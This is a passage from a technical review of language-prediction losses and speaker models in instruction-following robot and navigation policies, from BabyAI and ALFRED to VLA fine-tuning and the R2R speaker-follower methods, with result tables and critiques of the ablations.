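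Hejna and colleagues tested each agent on 500 unseen BossLevel tasks:

| Demonstrations | Success, actions only | Success, actions and steps |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 37.3% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 39.9% | 55.4% |
| 50,000 | 40.2% | 70.3% |
| 100,000 | 48.4% | 78.6% |
| 200,000 | 68.7% | 81.8% |

The two largest datasets had one training run per method and the others had two, but a gain of 30 points is hard to attribute to chance. The loss made little difference with 12,500 demonstrations, and its advantage shrank again at 200,000, where the policy seems to learn much of the same thing from the actions alone.

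Only some of the demonstrations need descriptions. With 50,000 demonstrations, half of them described, the success rate was 68.6%. With 25,000 demonstrations, half of them described, it was 50.3%, still higher than the 40.2% from 50,000 demonstrations without descriptions. In BabyAI, adding 12,500 descriptions therefore helped more than adding 25,000 demonstrations. The expert's script generated the descriptions automatically, but for a physical robot somebody would usually have to write them.

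Other extra tasks helped much less. With 50,000 demonstrations, an agent that predicted its future actions instead of the steps reached 37.0%, and one with a self-supervised visual objective reached 45.8%. A two-part system, in which one network wrote out the steps and another read and executed them, reached 36.8%. Hejna and colleagues point out that a single wrong word, such as "red door" for "blue door", can ruin a plan that the robot has to read. The same mistake by their decoder doesn't affect what the robot does, because the policy never reads the decoder's output.

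In the control most relevant to instruction prediction in general, the decoder predicted the goal text, which the policy already received as an input. With 50,000 demonstrations, the policy succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 40.2% when it was trained on actions alone. With 25,000, the rates were 39.6% and 39.9%. Predicting the agent's own instruction therefore barely helped here, while predicting the steps raised success by 30 points. Predicting the instruction probably helped so little because the network could copy the goal text from its input.

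The improvement didn't come from interpreting the goal better, either. When the agent received the goal through GPT-2, a language model already trained on text, success was 47.6% with the larger dataset and 37.6% with the smaller one. Predicting steps also helped more on levels that required more planning. It raised success from 88.6% to 91.0% on GoTo, where the agent only has to find an object, and from 72.5% to 86.2% on the intermediate SynthLoc level.

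These results are evidence that the agent planned better. The improved agent carried out more of its instructions, since completing a BossLevel task requires doing what the goal asks. But the experiments don't show that an agent that had been ignoring its goal began to use it.

### Why the loss did nothing on ALFRED

The same loss made almost no difference on ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated homes. ALFRED normally gives the agent both a goal and the steps to reach it. Hejna and colleagues removed the steps from the input and trained the policy to predict them instead, using 42,000 demonstrations. The success rate was 28.3% without the loss and 28.5% with it.

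Their explanation is that the steps could already be inferred from the goals. If the goal is "put a watch on the table", the steps are to pick up the watch, go to the table and put the watch down. To test this, they trained decoders to predict the steps from the goal text, with and without the observations, and measured how many words or word fragments each predicted correctly.

| Environment | Accuracy from goal | Accuracy from goal and observations | Effect of the loss on success |
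|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, 50,000 demonstrations | 86.4% | 92.4% | 40.2% to 70.3% |
| Crafting, 3,300 demonstrations | 53.8% | 65.1% | 74.5% to 74.5% |
| ALFRED, 42,000 demonstrations | 96.9% | 99.0% | 28.3% to 28.5% |

This is consistent with the limit on what a model can learn from a loss when the target is already known. On ALFRED, the decoder can predict the instructions almost entirely from the goal, so the loss does little to make the encoder learn anything new about the scene. The test is also inexpensive, and someone could run it before paying for annotations.

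The gap between the two accuracies doesn't predict the size of the gain, though. In the Crafting environment, where the agent has to make an item in up to five steps, observations helped the decoder most, yet the loss had no effect on success with the same 3,300 demonstrations. With 1,100 and 2,200 demonstrations, it added about five points, roughly the size of the variation between runs. People wrote the Crafting descriptions, so some of the decoder's errors are probably different wordings of the same thing. A large gap seems necessary for the loss to help, but not sufficient. And with only three environments, the null result on ALFRED could have another cause, such as visual difficulty that a better plan wouldn't fix.

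In BabyAI, too, the decoder's accuracy is a poor guide to the policy's success. When the number of demonstrations increased from 12,500 to 50,000, accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 91.2%, while success rose from 39.4% to 70.3%. Most words in a step are easy to guess, and the few that name the right object matter far more for success.

### Subtasks and movements in recent VLAs

VLAs can get similar training from text about the current subtask or the arm's next movement. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) has a VLA write out its reasoning before acting, including lines such as "Move right". The generated words are also an input to the action, so any benefit may come from that input rather than from better features learned by predicting the words. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) separates these effects by sometimes withholding the reasoning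 during training, so that the same policy can act with or without it. Models that learn from the text but don't generate it while acting also act sooner.

*FOCAL-VLA* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA in this second way. It fine-tunes $\pi_{0.5}$, which had already learned to predict subtasks in its original training. During fine-tuning, a language branch learns to name the current subtask from the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. An attention mask stops the action layers from reading the correct answer, and the branch is switched off when the robot acts. The complete method raised success on RoboCasa from 55.2% to 63.4%, but it also added two losses about the scene's geometry and future motion. Every ablation kept the subtask loss, so these results don't show whether naming the subtask helped.

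In *VLAFlow*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained the same four-billion-parameter vision-language model and action expert on about 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without a language loss, which trained the model to describe the recorded movement in words. A template generated the descriptions from the actions. The loss had a weight of 0.1 and applied only in pre-training, and the robot never generated a description while acting.

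The table shows success rates after fine-tuning. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera, lighting, object layout or wording of the LIBERO tasks, among other things. WidowX and RT-1 are the two robots in SimplerEnv.

| Pre-training on robot data | LIBERO-Plus, overall | LIBERO-Plus, reworded instructions | WidowX | RT-1, matched visuals | RT-1, varied visuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 71.0% | 59.6% | 75.7% | 60.4% |
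| Actions only | 68.8% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 68.2% | 55.5% |
| Actions and descriptions | 72.3% | 84.6% | 65.6% | 74.6% | 59.2% |
| Actions and shuffled descriptions | 65.8% | – | 47.1% | 73.2% | 33.3% |
| Actions only, vision-language model frozen | 74.9% | 86.6% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 66.0% |
| Actions and future visual features | 72.6% | 86.2% | 74.5% | 86.7% | 71.1% |

Compared with pre-training on actions alone, the descriptions added 3.5 points on LIBERO-Plus overall and 9.2 points on reworded instructions. They made no difference on WidowX. On RT-1, pre-training on actions alone had made the model worse than no robot pre-training, and most of the gain from the descriptions came from recovering that loss.

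Freezing the vision-language model worked even better on reworded instructions, with no word prediction. This suggests that much of the gain from predicting instructions came from preserving the model's existing language ability. But freezing has a drawback, as the WidowX score shows, so a loss that preserves this ability while the model keeps learning from actions could still be better.

The shuffled runs paired each example with the description of another example's movement. Performance dropped, which rules out the idea that any text-prediction loss would have worked as well. But the drop doesn't measure how much correct descriptions help, because shuffled ones mislead the model. The shuffled model did worse than the model with no descriptions on three of the four available measures, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge the problem of contradictory training signals.

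Another ablation blocked the action loss from changing the vision-language model, so only the descriptions trained it. The LIBERO-Plus score fell from 72.3% to 45.8%. The frozen model scored 74.9%, so if both went through the same fine-tuning, learning to describe movements made the features much worse for control than freezing them did. Training on descriptions seems to help only when the action loss also trains the same features.

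### One word for the direction of motion

*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reduces the description to a single word. Its method, Anchor-Align, averages the recorded movement over the next few steps and discards the example if the arm hardly moves. Otherwise, it finds the axis with the largest movement and labels the example "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" or "backward". The model has to predict that word from its hidden state just before it produces an action.

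This hidden state contains both the instruction and the image, but the policy can't get the direction by copying the instruction, which doesn't state it. However, the label comes from the same recording as the action target, so a policy that guesses its task from the scene can predict the direction about as well as one that uses the instruction, and the loss doesn't directly distinguish between them.

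The method also includes an anchoring loss, which penalises the model's internal states for drifting from those of a frozen copy. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost 94% of its accuracy on a test of visual questions within 10,000 steps. With the full method, it kept about 65% of its original accuracy. Dalal and colleagues tested the losses separately on LIBERO-Plus and on LIBERO-PRO, which rewords instructions, replaces objects or swaps their positions.

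| Fine-tuning | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Actions and direction words | 65.9% | 88.6% |
| Actions and anchoring | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Actions, anchoring and direction words | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| Actions, anchoring and permuted direction words | 61.4% | 84.9% |
| Actions, anchoring and unrelated words | 63.3% | 85.7% |

The direction words added 4.9 and 3.5 points to plain fine-tuning, and 3.8 and 3.0 points on top of anchoring. Standard deviations across repeated training runs of the plain and full versions were at most 0.7 points, so these gains are probably real. They are much smaller than the gain in BabyAI, where the predicted text gave the network information about steps it would otherwise have had to infer.

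In the last two rows, each direction has its own fixed label, but the labels are wrong. Forward motion is labelled "right" in one control and "purple" in the other. Dalal and colleagues conclude from the low scores that the benefit depends on matching words to movements. But both controls kept the anchoring loss, so they should be compared with anchoring alone. Relative to that baseline, the wrong words lowered LIBERO-PRO scores by between 4.8 and 6.7 points. The layer that turns hidden states into words was frozen, so labelling forward motion "purple" forces the model to shift its features towards an unrelated meaning. That could hurt performance even if correct words had no special value. A more informative control would predict the same six directions through a new output layer, with no words attached.

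Adding the direction loss made the direction of motion much easier to read from the model's hidden state in familiar scenes, but there is little sign that it did so in unfamiliar ones. A probe fitted on the LIBERO Spatial suite read the direction correctly there 70.7% of the time with anchoring alone and 94.4% with the direction loss added. On the Object suite, which was new to the probe, accuracy rose only from 28.5% to 30.3%, a difference within sampling error for 1,500 examples.

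Dalal and colleagues also asked the models in words which way the gripper should move, and compared the answer with the actual movement. The two agreed 16.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, which is about chance for six equally likely directions, and 78.4% of the time with Anchor-Align. Within Anchor-Align's trials, agreement correlated with success at 0.51. They say this doesn't establish causation, and an easy scene could well lead to both a correct answer and a successful movement.

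### Do the predictions have to be words?

Predicting something other than language can also improve a policy. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of training examples and used each one to predict either actions or something else. When half of the examples went to predicting visual features of future images, the best version succeeded on 98.15% of LIBERO trials, compared with 96.50% when every example went to actions. On CALVIN, where a robot has to complete up to five instructions in a row, the best version completed an average of 4.45, compared with 4.31.

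The choice of target mattered. Some models instead predicted "latent actions", short codes for how one image changes into another, and their CALVIN averages ranged from 3.47 to 4.43. Shen and colleagues didn't test verbal descriptions, but Xia and colleagues did. Predicting future visual features beat predicting descriptions on every measure in their table, even on reworded instructions. The comparison is rough, because the visual version also received extra image features and kept its additional loss during fine-tuning. Still, these results give little support to the idea that the gains depend on language.

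### Better scores and obedience

Most of these benchmarks wouldn't reveal a policy that ignores its instruction. Rewording the instruction in a familiar scene doesn't change the task, so a policy can succeed by doing the usual task for that scene whatever the words are. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that OpenVLA-OFT did this on the Object suite.

Dalal and colleagues ran a more direct test on a physical arm. The instructions in the demonstrations always named a green mug, but the test instruction named a pink one, with both mugs on the table. After ordinary fine-tuning, the arm picked up the green mug in 90% of 20 trials. With Anchor-Align, it picked up the pink mug every time but placed it on the plate in only 40% of trials. In another test, the instruction named one of three vegetables or fruits in a cluttered scene. Anchor-Align raised success from 40% to 85% with one model and from 45% to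 70% with another.

These gains in following instructions are large, but the direction words may not have caused them. Every mug demonstration had the same instruction, so the recordings could not have taught the arm to choose by colour. That ability must have come from the vision-language model's pretraining, and the anchoring loss was designed to preserve what the model learned there. The experiments on physical robots compared only the full method with ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show whether predicting the direction of motion helped.

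## How does a separate speaker model help a navigation policy?

A model that turns routes into instructions doesn't have to share any layers with the policy. In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained such a model, called the speaker, separately. During training, the speaker wrote instructions for extra routes, and the policy practised on them. At test time, it scored the policy's proposed routes to help the system choose the one that best fitted the instruction. Most of the speaker's benefit in that paper came from scoring routes, but this requires the agent to walk very far, and later work has mostly kept only the extra training instructions.

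### The follower and the speaker

The follower is an ordinary R2R policy. Given an instruction $d$, it assigns a probability $P_F(r\mid d)$ to each route $r$, one step at a time. The speaker assigns a probability $P_S(d\mid r)$ to each instruction, one word at a time, after processing the images and movements along the whole route. Both are recurrent networks trained on the human-written instructions in R2R. The speaker's loss compares its words with a person's description of a recorded route, so it sends no gradient to the follower. The speaker can affect the robot only through the data it generates or the routes it helps to select.

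To create extra training data, Fried and colleagues sampled 178,000 routes through the training buildings, using the same shortest-path method as R2R, and had the speaker write an instruction for each one. The follower trained for 50,000 iterations on the synthetic and human instructions together. Because the synthetic instructions are noisy, it then trained for another 20,000 on the human ones alone.

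Besides enlarging the dataset, the speaker's instructions may make it harder to guess the instruction from the starting view, because they pair each starting point with more destinations. Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, count about 190,000 possible routes in the training buildings, and R2R describes only a small fraction of them. Describing many more is an easy way to get several tasks per scene, which Lian and colleagues recommend for robot arms. Fried and colleagues didn't measure whether the added instructions made their follower rely more on the words.

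### Which route would explain the instruction?

The speaker's second use comes from the Rational Speech Acts framework, a model of conversation in which speaker and listener each reason about how the other would behave. A listener of this kind works out what would have led someone to choose these particular words. For a navigator, that means finding the route that a person was most probably describing. Bayes' rule gives

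$$P(r\mid d) = \frac{P_S(d\mid r)\,P(r)}{P(d)}$$

If every route is equally likely beforehand, $P(r)$ is constant and the best route is the one with the highest $P_S(d\mid r)$. For a fixed instruction, this route also has the highest pointwise mutual information, $\log P_S(d\mid r)/P(d)$, because $P(d)$ is the same for every route. A habit from the training data, such as always entering the nearest bedroom, is part of $P(r)$, which this rule ignores.

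Scoring every possible route would take too long, and the speaker may give unreliable scores to routes unlike those in its training data. Fried and colleagues therefore let the follower propose up to 40 candidates, $R(d)$, and choose among them with a weighted combination of both models:

$$\hat r = \underset{r\in R(d)}{\arg\max}\; P_S(d\mid r)^{\lambda}\,P_F(r\mid d)^{1-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0$ only the follower's score counts, and with $\lambda=1$ only the speaker's does.

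In one of their examples, a hall leads to two bedrooms, and the instruction is to walk into the bedroom and turn left at the table clock. The follower alone went into the bedroom without a clock. Suppose the two models gave these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Route A, no clock | Route B, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Follower, $P_F(r\mid d)$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Speaker, $P_S(d\mid r)$ | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
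| Combined score, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.0035 | 0.020 |
| Combined score, $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.00003 | 0.0013 |

The speaker's probabilities are tiny because each covers a whole sentence, but only their ratio matters. The words are 50 times as probable for route B as for route A, which outweighs the follower's mild preference for A at any $\lambda$ above about 0.09.

The assumption that all routes are equally likely matters. Both models could be exactly right only if people took route A 75 times as often as route B, in which case A would be the better guess. More plausibly, the follower guessed, because it has to choose a door from the hall before it can see into either room. The speaker gets images from inside both rooms, so part of its advantage is that it judges a route after someone has looked at where it goes.

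Fried and colleagues got the best validation results with $\lambda = 0.95$, and using the speaker's score alone worked nearly as well. The choice of route therefore depended mostly on the speaker's score, although the follower still determined the 40 candidate routes.

### How much each part contributed

The system also included a change that had nothing to do with the speaker. The earlier R2R agent saw only what was in front of it and turned 30 degrees at a time. The new follower sees all the way round and directly picks the neighbouring viewpoint to move to. Fried and colleagues call this a panoramic action space, and they tested all eight combinations of the three components:

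| Speaker writes extra data | Speaker ranks routes | Panoramic actions | Success, training buildings | Success, new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 40.3% | 19.9% |
| Yes | No | No | 46.8% | 24.6% |
| No | Yes | No | 51.5% | 34.5% |
| No | No | Yes | 52.1% | 31.2% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 57.2% | 39.3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 66.4% | 35.5% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 63.3% | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 70.1% | 54.6% |

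In new buildings, the extra data added between 4.3 and 5.1 points, depending on which other components were used. Panoramic actions added between 10.9 and 15.3 points, and ranking added between 14.6 and 19.1.

The ranking figures overstate how much the speaker helps, because they compare a system that explores many routes with one that commits to each step as it goes. With the extra data and panoramic actions, success in new buildings rose from 35.5% to 43.7% when the follower searched and ranked the candidates by itself, and then to 54.6% when the speaker's score was added. So 8.2 of the 19.1 points came from the search and 10.9 from the speaker. In the training buildings, the speaker added only 1.7 points to the same search, probably because the follower's own scores were already good there. The search doesn't need to be very wide, since five candidates were enough for 50.3% in new buildings.

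### The cost of looking first

A robot in an unfamiliar building can't inspect 40 routes without walking them. The R2R challenge, a public competition with a hidden test set, required entrants to record every movement, so Fried and colleagues had their simulated robot walk the whole search. It took one step along a candidate route, walked back to where another branched off, took a step along that one, and so on. The search raised its success rate from 35.1% to 53.5%, but also raised the average distance it walked per instruction from 14.8 metres to 1,257 metres, for routes of about ten metres.

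Navigation researchers usually report a second score that penalises detours, called success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,\,l_i)}$$

$S_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, $l_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the distance the robot walked. Tan and colleagues report a leaderboard SPL of 0.01 with the search and 0.28 without it.

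During the search, the robot came within three metres of the goal on 96% of attempts, so it usually passed the right place but stopped somewhere else. Not every pass produced a candidate route that ended there, but better judging of the candidates would probably have helped more than further exploration.

Tan and colleagues point out that the search is more reasonable for a robot that already has stored images of the building, since it can compare routes in memory. The problem may be harder for a robot arm because, unlike a navigator that can walk back to the hall, an arm can't undo knocking over a glass before trying a second candidate. Ranking an arm's movements with a speaker would require a simulator or a model that predicts what each movement would do.

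Ranking also doesn't change the follower's weights. Without the speaker and the search, the same policy returns to 35%, so the improvement comes from the combined system and isn't evidence that the policy contains a goal variable. But because the speaker stays outside the policy, it can't develop a private code with the follower, just as a frozen decoder can't. Its mistakes also do less harm than they could if the follower were trained to maximize its score, because it only ranks 40 candidates, all of them plausible under the follower.

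### Practising on the speaker's instructions

Tan and colleagues focused on using the speaker for training. They call this back-translation, after a machine translation method that creates new training pairs by translating unpaired target-language text back into the source language. In navigation, the speaker creates new pairs by writing instructions for routes that have none.

A lack of variety in the training buildings limited the gains. The agent improved faster when additional data came from new buildings than when the same amount came from buildings already in the training set. By the paper's extrapolation, success in new buildings would reach only about 52% even if people described all 190,000 routes in the training buildings.

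Their remedy, environmental dropout, makes an existing building look like a different one. The policy receives each image as a list of 2,048 numbers. Ordinary dropout sets a random selection of these to zero in each view, which is a bit like removing a chair from one photograph while leaving it in the next. Environmental dropout uses the same selection throughout the building:

$$f'_{t,i} = f_{t,i}\odot \xi^{E}$$

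Here $f_{t,i}$ is the list for view $i$ at step $t$, $\xi^E$ is the mask for building $E$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two number by number. The speaker then describes routes through the altered building, and the follower learns to follow those descriptions there.

Before back-translation, the follower succeeded 46.5% of the time in new buildings. Ordinary back-translation raised this to 48.2%, and back-translation with environmental dropout raised it to 52.2%. When the speaker and the follower had different masks, success was only 49.0%. This suggests that the instruction has to match what the follower can see, and that varied wording alone isn't enough.

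The resulting agent, usually called EnvDrop, also provides a useful comparison between practising on the speaker's instructions and searching at test time. On the test set:

| Method | Success | SPL | Metres walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 51.5% | 0.47 | 11.7 |
| Search and reranking | 68.9% | 0.01 | 687 |
| Single run after practice in the test buildings | 63.9% | 0.61 | 9.8 |

For the last row, the speaker wrote instructions for routes in the test buildings, and the follower trained on them before it received any of the human instructions. The distance excludes the exploration this required. This practice gave about 70% of the improvement that search gave, and afterwards the policy could act without the speaker. Some of the improvement must come from knowing the buildings, though, because in the equivalent validation experiment, success in the original training buildings fell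 from 62.1% to 54.7%.

### How good are the speaker's instructions?

In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), 37 people made 11,886 attempts to find their way through the simulated buildings, using instructions from the two speaker models, a template program, or other people. Some of the human instructions contained deliberate errors.

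| Source of the instructions | Success, speakers' training buildings | Success, new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower | 42.3% | 35.8% |
| EnvDrop | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| Template | 43.6% | – |
| People, objects and places swapped | 51.3% | – |
| People, directions swapped | 58.9% | – |
| People, phrases removed, repeated or reordered | 62.6% | – |
| People | 75.1% | – |

People did better with human instructions that confused left and right than with instructions generated by either speaker model. The human instructions were more than twice as long, about 54 words compared with 22 to 25, so readers had more landmarks to help them recover from the errors. But people did no better with the template instructions, which averaged 71 words, than with the speaker models' instructions, so length alone can't explain the difference.

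Even instructions this poor improve a follower, probably in part because the follower also trains on human instructions, which can correct some of what it learned from the bad ones. Many synthetic instructions are also partly right. Ranking routes is easier for a speaker than writing instructions, because the speaker only has to give a person's words a higher probability for the correct route than for the other candidates.

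Instruction quality does matter for training. Zhao and colleagues built a model that scores how well an instruction matches a route, and used it to rank the Speaker-Follower data. Agents trained on the highest-ranked part did consistently better than agents trained on a random sample of the same size.

Measuring quality automatically is harder. Researchers had mostly compared a speaker's words with reference instructions, using scores such as BLEU, which counts overlapping phrases. Zhao and colleagues found that BLEU and three similar scores had no useful relation to whether people reached the goal. SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that two texts mention, was useful, but only when averaged over many instructions. BLEU's weakness makes the results of *FOAM* (2022) hard to interpret. *FOAM* made the speaker take account of the follower, and its BLEU score in new buildings was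 31.10, compared with 31.13 for EnvDrop's speaker.

*PASTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether a better speaker produces a better follower. Its speaker also learns to estimate how far through the route each word belongs, and with the same image features it raised the SPICE score in new buildings from 20.5 to 21.5. The team used the speaker's instructions to train four existing followers. Test success rose from 51% to 56% for EnvDrop, but only from 69% to 70% for DUET, the strongest of the four. Better wording may not explain all of EnvDrop's gain, since *PASTS* used 665,206 routes, while Zhao and colleagues put the earlier speakers' datasets at about 170,000. The stronger followers had also been extensively pre-trained, which left less for the new speaker to add.

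### Letting the navigator check the speaker

By 2024, researchers had millions of synthetic instructions, and adding more no longer helped much. In *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the same navigator separately on human and synthetic instructions. It succeeded in new buildings 65.9% of the time after training on R2R's 14,000 human instructions, and 63.9% of the time after training on 4.9 million synthetic instructions from 800 buildings.

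Their flywheel uses the navigator to filter the speaker's work:

1. Train a speaker on R2R and have it describe about three million unlabelled routes.
2. Train a navigator on those descriptions, then fine-tune it on R2R.
3. Give the navigator each description and compare the route it takes with the original.
4. Keep the descriptions that lead it along nearly the same route. Train the next speaker on those that it followed perfectly.
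5. Have the new speaker rewrite the rejected descriptions, and repeat.

After three rounds, the group had about 20 million instructions in 860 buildings.

| Stage | Success, new buildings | SPL | Speaker's SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with EnvDrop's speaker | 78.6% | 69.9 | 21.8 |
| Round 1 | 82.4% | 75.9 | 23.7 |
| Round 2 | 83.6% | 77.3 | 25.2 |
| Round 3 | 84.4% | 77.6 | 25.7 |

These SPL scores are percentages, so 69.9 corresponds to 0.699 on the earlier scale. Most of the improvement came before the loop had any effect. Replacing EnvDrop's small speaker with a pretrained eight-billion-parameter model in round 1 raised success by 3.8 points. The next two rounds of filtering and rewriting added a total of 2.0 points.

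There is independent evidence that a navigator can assess the quality of instructions, though not very well. Zhao and colleagues found that the combined scores of three navigators agreed only weakly with whether people succeeded in following the instructions, with a rank correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The flywheel's navigator was much stronger than theirs. When it was used to select about half of 783 synthetic instructions, the average SPICE score rose from 23.7 to 25.4, compared with 24.4 when selecting with CLIP, a general model for matching images to text.

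The filter can keep a vague or wrong description, because a navigator that can predict the route from the building's layout will take it anyway. Running a navigator without instructions on the same routes would show how often this happens. The speaker and navigator could also reinforce each other's mistakes, because each trains on data that the other produced or selected. Fine-tuning on human instructions limits this. R2R's test instructions also come from people, so its scores measure how well the navigator follows human instructions.

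Results on R4R are better evidence that the navigator follows the instructions. R4R is a version of the benchmark with longer, winding routes, so heading straight for a likely destination is a poor strategy. The flywheel's navigator succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the best earlier agent. It scored 44.6, compared with 34.0, on a measure that also requires staying close to the described route.

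*Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) merges the speaker and the navigation policy into one nine-billion-parameter network, RSI-Nav, which describes routes when given one prompt and follows instructions when given another. It works through unlabelled routes in batches of 16,384. For each route, the network writes an instruction, tries to follow it, and keeps the instruction if the attempt reaches the goal without too long a detour. After each batch, it trains on both tasks.

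Because the tasks share all their weights, learning to describe routes works much like an instruction-prediction loss on the policy itself. Unlike a separate speaker's loss, this loss updates the policy's parameters. But it applies when the network reads the images and actions of a finished route, and the network could learn to describe routes well without using the instruction when it acts. Training on both tasks may still give words and movements a shared representation, but the execution check can't be used to confirm this because it only decides which examples to keep.

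### R2R in 2026

The flywheel's final navigator succeeded 85% of the time on the R2R test set, compared with 86% for people. Its SPL was 78, compared with 76 for people, so its routes were slightly more efficient. Agents published since then have generally not come close. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports 74% on the test set. On the validation set's new buildings, where the flywheel reached 86%, *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) reports 78.3% and *P3Nav* (2026) reports 76%. General-purpose models without navigation training are well behind. The best such agent in *CMMR-VLN* (2026) runs on GPT-4o and reached 52%.

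Most of the competition has also moved away from the original benchmark. Much recent work uses R2R-CE, in which the robot turns and moves forward in small steps instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints. The organisers retired the R2R-CE test server in January 2026, according to *PoseVLN* (2026), so groups now compare results on the validation set's new buildings. The flywheel's navigator reached 65% there, *PoseVLN* 64.6%, and RSI-Nav 68.6%. RSI-Nav improved on its own starting point through the loop, but it is also a much larger and newer model than the flywheel's navigator, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the loop's effect.

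Success rates in simulation also overstate how well these systems work on a physical robot. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, ran several of them in ten real scenes. One camera-only policy's success rate fell from 61% in simulation to 22% in the real scenes. A system that planned waypoints and used a separate controller to move succeeded 51% of the time.

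Leading systems still depend on speakers, mainly for training data. RSI-Nav started with instructions from the flywheel, EnvDrop and the ScaleVLN dataset, whose instructions EnvDrop's speaker wrote. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) doesn't count EnvDrop's data as extra when it compares systems. In *SimpleVLN* (2026), a general multimodal language model acts as the speaker, writing instructions from a list of turns, rooms and objects along each new route. Such models can also repair a speaker's output. *General Scene Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) used one to correct synthetic instructions, which an existing navigator then followed more successfully. In *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), language models only paraphrase existing instructions, so they add no new routes.

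*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) moves instruction writing into the training run. As the navigator explores, the system describes the path it took, checks the description, and trains the navigator on the pair. A route with a wrong turn then serves as a correct example of a different instruction. By contrast, a reward for describable routes, like the one Wang, Huang and colleagues used in 2018, trains the navigator to change its route to fit the original instruction.

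## Does navigation improve when the instruction must be recoverable from the agent's route?

Ranking finished routes with a speaker doesn't change the follower, but two older methods use a speaker to train it. One rewards the follower for walking routes from which a speaker can recover the instruction, and the other adds a loss for recovering the instruction from demonstrated routes. Both improved results in new buildings by two or three points. Later experiments suggest that learning to describe routes helps a navigator, but there is much less evidence that training it to take routes that can be described also helps.

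### A reward for describable routes

Wang and colleagues called their 2018 method Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching (RCM). Its critic is a speaker that they trained on human instructions and then froze. For an instruction $d$ and the route $r$ that the navigator walked, the critic's reward is

$$R_{\text{critic}} = P_\beta(d\mid r)$$

normalised by the length of the instruction. Here $\beta$ stands for the critic's parameters. The navigator first learns from demonstrations and then by trial and error, where the total reward for an action is

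$$A_t = R_{\text{goal}}(s_t,a_t) + \delta\,R_{\text{critic}}$$

$R_{\text{goal}}$ measures how much closer this action and later ones bring the navigator to the goal, plus a bonus for success. The weight $\delta$ scales the critic's contribution. Training adjusts the navigator's parameters along $A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, which makes actions on well-rewarded routes more likely.

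The critic gives every action on a route the same score, so the score doesn't show which turn was wrong. The critic also gives higher scores to instructions with predictable wording, whatever the route. This adds noise to the gradient estimate but doesn't bias it, because it adds the same constant to the reward of every route for a given instruction.

| Training | Success, training buildings | Success, new buildings |
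|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 66.9% | 37.7% |
| With goal reward | 67.6% | 40.6% |
| With goal reward and critic | 67.4% | 42.5% |

The critic added 1.9 points in new buildings and nothing in the training buildings. With 2,349 validation instructions, sampling error alone is about one point on each score, so the gain is probably real but could easily be half or twice as large. Wang and colleagues suggest the navigator needs extra supervision more in new buildings because it hasn't explored them.

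A high score from the critic doesn't guarantee success. In one example, the navigator had to go downstairs and find the laundry room. It got most of the route right but stopped 5.5 metres from the goal, and the critic scored the route 0.54. A successful route for a different instruction scored 0.53. The example shows that a route can match most of the words and still miss the goal, which often depends on the last few words. It doesn't show that the critic would prefer a wrong route to the right one, because the two scores are for different instructions.

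Wang and colleagues also used the critic without any goal reward. The navigator tried several routes for each instruction and learned to imitate the one the critic scored highest. Doing this in the new buildings raised validation success to 61.3%. Doing it in the training buildings instead left success in new buildings almost unchanged, at 42.8%, although it shortened the average route from 14.8 to 11.5 metres. Most of the gain therefore came from practising in the buildings where the navigator would be tested, but the critic was good enough to guide that practice without being given the goal locations.

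### Retelling a demonstrated route

Zhu and colleagues trained the decoder together with the navigator. Their system, AuxRN, has a "trajectory retelling" loss and three others, for estimating progress, predicting the next turn, and judging whether an instruction matches a route. Adding only the retelling loss to the EnvDrop navigator raised SPL in new buildings from 42.89% to 45.24% and success from 46.4% to 49.3%. It helped more than any of the other three losses. All four together reached an SPL of 45.67%, only slightly more than retelling alone.

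Whether the decoder could have copied the instruction depends on which states it reads. In simplified notation, the navigator computes

$$v_t = \mathrm{Attn}(\text{views}_t;\, c_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(v_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad c_t = \mathrm{Attn}(\text{words};\, h_t)$$

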